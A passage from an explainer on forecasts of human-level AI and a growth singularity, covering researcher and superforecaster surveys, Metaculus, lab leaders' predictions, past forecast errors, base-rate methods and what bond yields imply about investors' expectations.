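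The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those months. The 2023 survey also invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave almost the same dates as the full group, so the wider pool does not explain the shift. If the answers could shift that far in one eventful year, the 2023 dates may be a poor guide to what the same researchers think after three more years of rapid progress.

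*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, reported a 50% chance that by 2060 machines will be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do. AI Impacts advises against comparing this forecast closely with its own results because the wording differs.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023 the 50% dates for the two questions were 69 years apart, and the gap was even larger in the earlier surveys, although the questions sound nearly equivalent. A machine that is better than people at every task a surgeon performs, for example, would seem to be a better surgeon. The gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer nearly the same question differently when its wording or context changes.

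Other answers conflict in the same way. In 2016, researchers expected machines to beat people at every task in 45 years, but whichever region they came from, they expected their own job, AI researcher, to take at least 80 years to automate. In 2023, they expected machines to beat people at every task in 24 years. Yet they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help, even though that is one of the tasks.

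*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the gap but does not choose between them:

- The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought particular obstacles to mind.
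- Some people may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only what would be feasible.

The answers also depended on how the survey asked for a date. It gave half the respondents to the question about tasks fixed probabilities and asked for the years. It gave the other half fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's was 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, since nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts.

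A newspaper could therefore have reported 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 as the date when AI overtakes people, all from the same survey. Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than any of these dates, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same each time the survey was run. Forecasts for both main questions moved sharply earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is good evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress in AI.

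### Would technology advance ten times faster?

One question in the AI Impacts surveys comes close to asking about a singularity in the growth sense. Respondents assume that machines better than people at every task will exist at some point, then estimate the chance that machine intelligence will make the worldwide pace of technological progress "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within two years of that point and within thirty.

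| Event after machines beat people at every task | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, e.g. tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% (50% in 2016) |

The median answers about faster progress were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 225 and 339 people answered each time. But individuals disagreed widely. In 2016, the middle half of the answers for the two-year period ranged from 5% to 50%.

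A tenfold increase in the pace of progress would bring a century of technology in a decade, which is one of the thresholds on the common scale for chart-breaking growth. But tenfold is only an example in the question, so a respondent who expected the pace to triple might reasonably have counted that as dramatic. The question also gives no unit for technological improvement and does not mention economic output.

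In both periods in the table, researchers gave dramatically faster progress a higher chance than AI vastly better than people. The typical respondent apparently thought that machines somewhat better than people could be enough to speed up technology, as the growth sense of the singularity allows.

The surveys also presented an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. In 2022, 33% called it likely or quite likely and 46% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. An even chance is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of faster progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty, which implies only about 26% after five years if the probability rises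 steadily between those points. Reading the argument first may have made respondents more receptive, and the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services.

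The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers collected from at least 264 experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

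The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

News reports can easily omit the words "assuming that it does". An expert who gives these answers thinks there is a 20% chance of no AGI this century, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 40%, not 50%, and it passes 50% in about 2057.

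The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist. A panelist who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 but expects colleagues to argue about it for four years should answer 2039. Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud with no sharp edge, which suggests that the argument could be long. These dates are therefore probably somewhat later than the panelists' own dates for AGI.

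Respondents to the same survey rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

| Importance of AI in 2040 | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
|---|---|---|
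| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

Electricity spread through the American economy without changing its long-run growth rate, so AI could reach level 8 without breaking the charts. World output doubled much faster after agriculture, so AI at level 9 or 10 could break them. On average, experts gave those two levels a combined 35% chance. That exceeds the chance of roughly 22% that the median expert's answers imply for agreed AGI by 2040, partly because averages give more weight to extreme views than medians do. Some panelists may also think that AI could transform the world before it meets that demanding definition of AGI. But the scale measures importance, and agriculture took thousands of years to have its full effect, so a high score for 2040 is weaker evidence about growth than a growth forecast would be.

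Panelists had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025. The superforecasters' average level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. On METR's chart of task lengths, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both dates may have been too late. If the best models could complete tasks that take a working week half the time by November 2026, and the usual ratio between task lengths at 50% and 80% success holds, they could already complete tasks of about seven to ten hours 80% of the time.

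### People who choose to forecast AI

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts submitted by anyone who wants to take part. One of its questions asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to meet four conditions, one of which requires robotic skill, such as assembling a complicated model from instructions. In 2023 the median forecast was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In early 2026, a listing preserved by Longterm Wiki gave August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

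The small move from 2031 to 2032 fits a wider pattern in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, which follows individual forecasters with good records. Only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, so the Metaculus figure from early 2026 may be later than what the same people would say now. The visualization also warns that a combined forecast can move without anyone changing their mind, because different people are answering. For example, if a hundred newcomers who expect AGI in 2028 join a Metaculus question, its median moves earlier.

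Respondents to an open online survey about AI progress in 2025 had still shorter timelines. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. This is earlier than the researchers' 2047 partly because the milestone leaves out physical work. A bigger reason is probably that people who seek out a survey of AI forecasts are likely to have followed AI closely and to expect a lot from it.

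### What people inside the laboratories expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic compared August polls of its own staff and the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve, rather than from better knowledge of current systems.

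Anthropic's staff have some grounds for those beliefs, because they work with unreleased models and see how each one compares with the last. But they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation that AI will become extremely powerful, and they benefit if investors share that expectation. The milestone is also narrower than AGI, since an AI could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a chemistry department.

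The heads of Google DeepMind have given earlier dates than those in the surveys. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or by late 2029. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

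Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reported in November that Legg, another of the company's founders, put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%. By "minimal", Legg means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is far easier than rediscovering general relativity. Both forecasts could therefore be right, with minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and Hassabis's version a year or two later.

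Hassabis and Legg have led AI research for many years and have seen research that almost no survey respondent has. But their company competes for money and staff, and claiming that AGI is close helps it attract both. Their forecasts may still be right, but this interest makes their public statements weaker evidence than the same statements from somebody with nothing to gain. Legg's forecast is more useful than Hassabis's because he gives it a 35% chance of being wrong, and readers can check it at the end of 2027.

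### How much weight the answers can bear

Only 15% of the people invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded, and they might differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It then compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond. The survey therefore underrepresents the companies that build the most advanced AI. AI Impacts found no sign that enthusiasts dominated the responses, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. This reduces the concern about bias, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had not studied the question closely.

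Earlier surveys had the opposite problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people in a well-known survey from 2012 and 2013 were attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who devote their careers to building AGI may be more inclined to expect it early. Only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

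A large sample reduces only the errors that people make independently. If 1,714 researchers each miss the true date by about 20 years in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by about six months. But if they have all read the same articles and share an error of ten years, their average will still be wrong by ten years. The researchers probably do share influences. Legg was one of many people in AI who took an interest in Kurzweil's forecasts, and thousands of researchers watched the launch of ChatGPT at the same time. The agreement between Hassabis and Legg also adds little evidence, because they work at the same company and know the same research.

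AI experts are also not necessarily good forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its respondents have no known skill at prediction and that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel included both AI experts and superforecasters, and their forecasts for AGI were only three years apart, so a lack of forecasting skill does not explain why the experts' dates are late.

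However, superforecasters earned their reputation on political and economic questions that were usually settled within months. No one has a track record of predicting when inventions will arrive decades ahead. Even success on short-term questions about AI may be a poor guide to long-term accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about how far AI is from human level.

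### Which answers put a singularity within ten years

The table converts each survey's result into a chance by the end of 2036 so that readers can compare them. The first three figures assume that probability rises steadily between the dates given in each survey.

| Source | Milestone | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | About 28% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | Just under 10% |
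| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 15% |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | First general AI system | Over 50% |
| Open online survey | AI better at every cognitive task | Over 50% |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | At least 65% |

Metaculus, the open survey and the laboratory leaders all forecast human-level AI within ten years. The two broad panels of experts do not, although both give it a chance too large to ignore. The people behind the earlier forecasts know more about recent AI or follow it more closely, but they are also more likely to have been drawn to the subject by high expectations. Either difference could explain why they expect human-level AI sooner, and the surveys cannot separate the two.

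Support for record-breaking change within ten years is much weaker. The researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated when machines would be better than humans at every task, and how likely progress was to become ten times faster within a given time after that. Together, their answers imply about an 8% chance that both happen by the end of 2036, if the delay between the two does not depend on when the machines arrive. The chance rises to about 11% if most of the probability for delays of two to thirty years falls in the earlier years. If early arrival always goes with a short delay, it reaches about 22%. Using the answers to the question about occupations instead would make all these figures much lower.

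Earlier dates for AI raise the estimated chance but leave it below 50%. If human-level AI arrives in August 2032, the Metaculus median, the researchers' answers about the delay imply a 25% to 37% chance that technology will be advancing about ten times as fast by the end of 2036. If Hassabis is right and AGI arrives in October 2029, the chance is 31% to 48%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers were imagining machines that could already do every physical task, which neither Legg's nor Hassabis's definition of AGI requires. They may also be too low, because the median answer about the delay has not changed since 2016, when few researchers had seen AI do any research.

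## How past forecasts turned out, and what base rates and market prices suggest

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Those old forecasts provide a way to check today's forecasts without a model of AI. Base rates and bond prices provide two more checks, though each requires its own assumptions.

### Has AGI always been twenty years away?

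*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common.

Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence for the old joke that AGI is always about twenty years away. A forecast of that length makes a researcher's work seem important, and nobody can prove it wrong in time to matter. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions, about a third, placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

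They found no support for a second theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

More troubling, the experts' predictions looked almost the same as everyone else's. Among non-experts, 13 of 33 predicted that AGI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala thought this unsurprising, because experts improve when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI may wait decades. They also argued that people can estimate how long hard work will take but not when an insight will come. Their example of such an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to find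 fourteen years later.

MIRI, the research institute that published the study, pointed out that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to announce a date. The 95 predictions may therefore make it look as if the field expected AI sooner than it did.

Newer forecasts are strong evidence against the joke that AGI always stays the same number of years away. If that were true, its expected date would become one year later every year. The AI Impacts surveys gave 2061 in 2016, so the 2023 survey should have given 2068. It gave 2047, which cut the expected wait from 45 years to 24. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* reports an even faster change on Metaculus, where the median went from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, so his expected wait has shrunk from thirty years to three.

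Forecasters' predicted dates have moved closer, so short timelines can no longer be dismissed by saying that the date never gets any nearer. The closer dates could still be wrong, because forecasters share influences and can all be wrong together.

### The recent errors run the other way

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. In March, Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

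By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, Cotra's first forecast was less than three months too slow and her correction was about five months too fast. METR's November tasks were more open-ended than the ones she had in mind, which may have lowered the result. When a quantity doubles several times a year, a forecast can be wrong by a factor of two and still miss the date by only a few months.

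Other errors were much larger. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
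| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on economic output and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

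Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

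Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a similar result from an earlier tournament, held in 2022. Participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on three well-known tests. In that tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050, while specialists in AI gave it 46%. So the group that expected AGI latest also underestimated short-term AI progress the most. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' dates from 2022, but not necessarily to their current ones, which are slightly earlier than the experts'.

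Forecasters also overestimated some developments. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best model scored 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, also found that OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion several months later than it predicted. Todd may have been too optimistic in predicting that the leading AI companies would have annual revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

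The misses in Todd's table also have a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd put many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Five misses from one wrong guess are much weaker evidence of a general bias than five unrelated misses would be. Todd had corrected that guess by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

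Critics of AI have made larger mistakes. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of Zitron, a prominent sceptic who called Meta a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose by 22% the following year. But Luu had also reviewed well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, in 2022 and found that their predictions and reasoning were generally wrong. Kurzweil's early date for human-level AI might prove right, but a single success is little evidence of how accurate a futurist's other predictions are.

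### Does faster AI mean earlier growth?

The forecasts that proved too slow were about AI's capabilities and revenue. Their errors are good evidence that some dates for AGI are too late, but much weaker evidence about the delay between AGI and record-breaking growth.

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2034 and record-breaking growth ten years later, in 2044. If AI progresses three years faster than the forecaster expects, which is roughly Todd's error on FrontierMath, AGI arrives in 2031 and record-breaking growth in 2041, still outside the ten-year limit. For the growth to arrive within the limit, the delay between AGI and record-breaking growth would also have to fall from ten years to five, and no benchmark measures that delay.

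AI revenue is closer to economic growth, but a hundred billion dollars is still less than 0.1% of world output.

The last row of Todd's table is about growth, and the cautious majority was right about it. But most people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s did not expect it by 2026 either, so today's ordinary economy fits both views.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening but reject an early singularity in the growth sense. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% much more reasonable. They contrast this with the 10% to 15% growth that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could bring, and note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.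 Nobody on either side has a track record on this question, because no economy has yet had AI that can do most intellectual work.

### What base rates suggest

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Using one for AGI is awkward because AGI has never happened, but the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* is

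*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Before any trials, the rule treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), so the chance of 70 failures is 1/71 and the chance of 80 is 1/81. Once 70 failures have happened, the chance that ten more follow is 1/81 divided by 1/71, or 71/81. The chance of at least one success in those ten trials is the remaining 10/81, about 12%.

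AI became a field of research in 1956, so 70 years have passed without AGI, and the rule gives a 12% chance of it arriving in the next ten. The result depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks serious attempts began with the neural networks of 2012 counts only 14 years without AGI and gets 10/25, or 40%.

The rule also has an absurd consequence. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair this by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, using evidence such as how often other ambitious research projects succeed. If that chance is 1/*k*, the formula becomes

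*m* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/179, or 5.6%, if the researchers of 1956 had a 1-in-100 chance in their first year, and 2.6% if they had a 1-in-300 chance.

Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson counted trials by the amount of research people had done and by the computing power they had used, both of which have grown enormously. Suppose each tenfold increase in the largest training run counts as one trial, and there have been 20 since 1956. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would add seven. Laplace's original rule then gives a chance of 7/28, or 25%, about twice the answer from counting years. If growth in compute slowed, fewer trials would fit into the decade and the chance would fall.

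After weighing these choices in 2021, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with other plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. If the 8% were spread evenly over the years from 2021 to 2036, about three percentage points would belong to years that have already passed, leaving a chance of roughly 5% for the next ten years.

The method therefore makes AGI look less likely after the six years in which AI improved the most. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the framework is a series of trials that each succeed or fail, so a year in which AI learns to do a week's work counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens. A commenter on a forum copy called the approach useless, partly because no event in the history of AI was clearly the "first trial". That goes too far, since a rough starting point is better than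 none, but a forecaster who relies on this method alone ignores nearly everything known about AI.

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to work out how far other evidence moves the baseline. If recent progress is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't, they multiply the baseline odds by five.

| Starting chance for the next ten years | Evidence five times as likely if AGI is near | Evidence ten times as likely if AGI is near |
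|---|---|---|
| 5% (Davidson, adjusted for the years since 2021) | 21% | 34% |
| 12% (Laplace's rule) | 41% | 58% |

The factor of five is a judgement, but it seems modest. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, earns large sums and solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. All this would be unlikely if AGI were still fifty years away. The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection are a reason for caution, because the people who made them had also seen machines do things that no machine had done before. Whatever the right factor is, forecasters who give AGI even odds within a decade rely more on recent evidence than on the base rate.

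The base rate for record-breaking growth is lower still. World output has not doubled within any four-year period since 1800. Laplace's rule gives a 4% chance that such a doubling will begin in the next ten years, before accounting for any evidence about AI.

### What investors would do if they expected a singularity

Bond prices combine the judgements of people who lose money when they are wrong. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these prices should show whether investors expect advanced AI soon.

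Somebody who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040, and would rather borrow and spend some of that wealth now. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone before 2040 also has little reason to save. If many people think either way, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation, has to rise. In the standard model,

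*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is expected growth, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%.

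When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

The formula assumes that everyone expects the same thing. If investors think a singularity is merely possible, the effect is much smaller. Andrews and Farboodi show in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) that an economy so rich that money no longer matters has the same effect on bond prices as extinction, because a bond is worthless to its owner in both cases. If a bond pays out in *h* years and the chance of either outcome before then is *p*, its yield rises by a factor of about (1/(1 − *p*))^(1/*h*).

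| Chance of extinction or unlimited wealth before the bond pays out | Added to the yearly yield of a 10-year bond | Added to the yearly yield of a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 26 points | 8.0 points |

If investors were nearly certain of a singularity within ten years, the effect on interest rates would be huge and obvious, but the effect of a one-in-ten chance would be easy to miss among all the other things that move rates.

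Explosive growth is also harder to detect in bond prices than unlimited wealth would be. If output grew by 30% a year only in the last two years of the decade, people would be about 1.7 times as rich, and a payment from a ten-year bond would still be well worth having.

### What rates have done

Real interest rates have risen. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds above 3% in August, close to its highest since the 2008 financial crisis. Expected inflation stayed at about 2.4%. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) likewise found that real yields accounted for most of the rise in ten-year yields since February. The nominal ten-year yield reached 5.34% at the start of October, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). It had fallen to 5.10% by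 15 October.

If expected inflation is still 2.4%, the real ten-year yield in mid-October was about 2.7%. Suppose it would be 1% without AI. By the formula behind the table, investors would then see about a 15% chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within ten years. The same calculation for 30-year bonds gives about 45% within thirty years.

Those figures greatly overstate the role of AI. Governments and AI companies are both borrowing heavily. According to the Chinese report, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies sold almost $220 billion of bonds in the first seven and a half months of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. Investors want a higher return before they will buy so many bonds, whatever they think about AGI. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise in real yields to these sales.

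Some strategists do think that bond yields reflect expectations of growth. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist who suggested that investors might be expecting an AI-driven productivity boom. Analysts at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through its effect on expected growth. If yields on 30-year bonds had risen by one percentage point and AI explained a fifth of that, the table's formula would give only a 6% chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within thirty years. A productivity boom is also far less than a singularity, and expecting one could raise yields even if nobody expected growth of 30%.

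### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

A more direct test is how bonds react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If impressive models made investors expect a singularity sooner, yields should have risen.

Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around AI model releases. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved earlier.

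In their simplest model, the average release made investors lower their estimate of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty such declines in the chance of an extreme outcome would total almost three percentage points. It is hard to believe that investors started with an estimate that high, unless other news kept raising it between releases, so something else is probably pushing yields down as well.

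Andrews and Farboodi discuss several ways AI could lower Treasury yields. AI may shift income towards rich households, which save more of it and buy safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that if markets fully priced in an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points. That would be enough to offset the rise in yields from a 19% chance of extinction or unlimited wealth within thirty years. If so, low yields are much weaker evidence against a singularity than Chow and colleagues supposed.

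Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tried to explain why the natural real interest rate, the rate that would prevail without temporary shocks, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

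Neither study covers the rise in yields during 2026, when AI made some of its most surprising advances. A test built around particular days would also miss gradual changes in expectations between releases. But the pattern may not have changed much. On 15 October, yields fell sharply despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, linked the fall to fears that AI would harm growth.

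### Could the market be wrong?

Investors who expect a singularity can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short, which makes money if yields rise. Holding the bet until the singularity has little appeal, because nobody could collect the winnings if AI killed everyone, and they would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. A trader can still profit earlier if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. But that could take years, and the trader has to cover any losses in the meantime. A belief held by a small group of well-informed people might therefore have little effect on bond prices.

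People may also respond to the prospect of AI differently from the people in the model. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years of life, somebody who expects the treatment might save more to afford it. Somebody who fears extinction might also keep saving, because they can prepare only for a future in which humanity survives.

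*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts a larger rise in interest rates than Chow and colleagues do. In its model, people expect AI to replace human labour and each household's share of the AI workers to depend on its wealth. Households therefore compete to build up wealth before the AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. In October, the yield on two-year US government bonds was below 5%, so few investors seem to be competing in this way. However, if households had never considered doing so, rates would stay low even if the AI were close.
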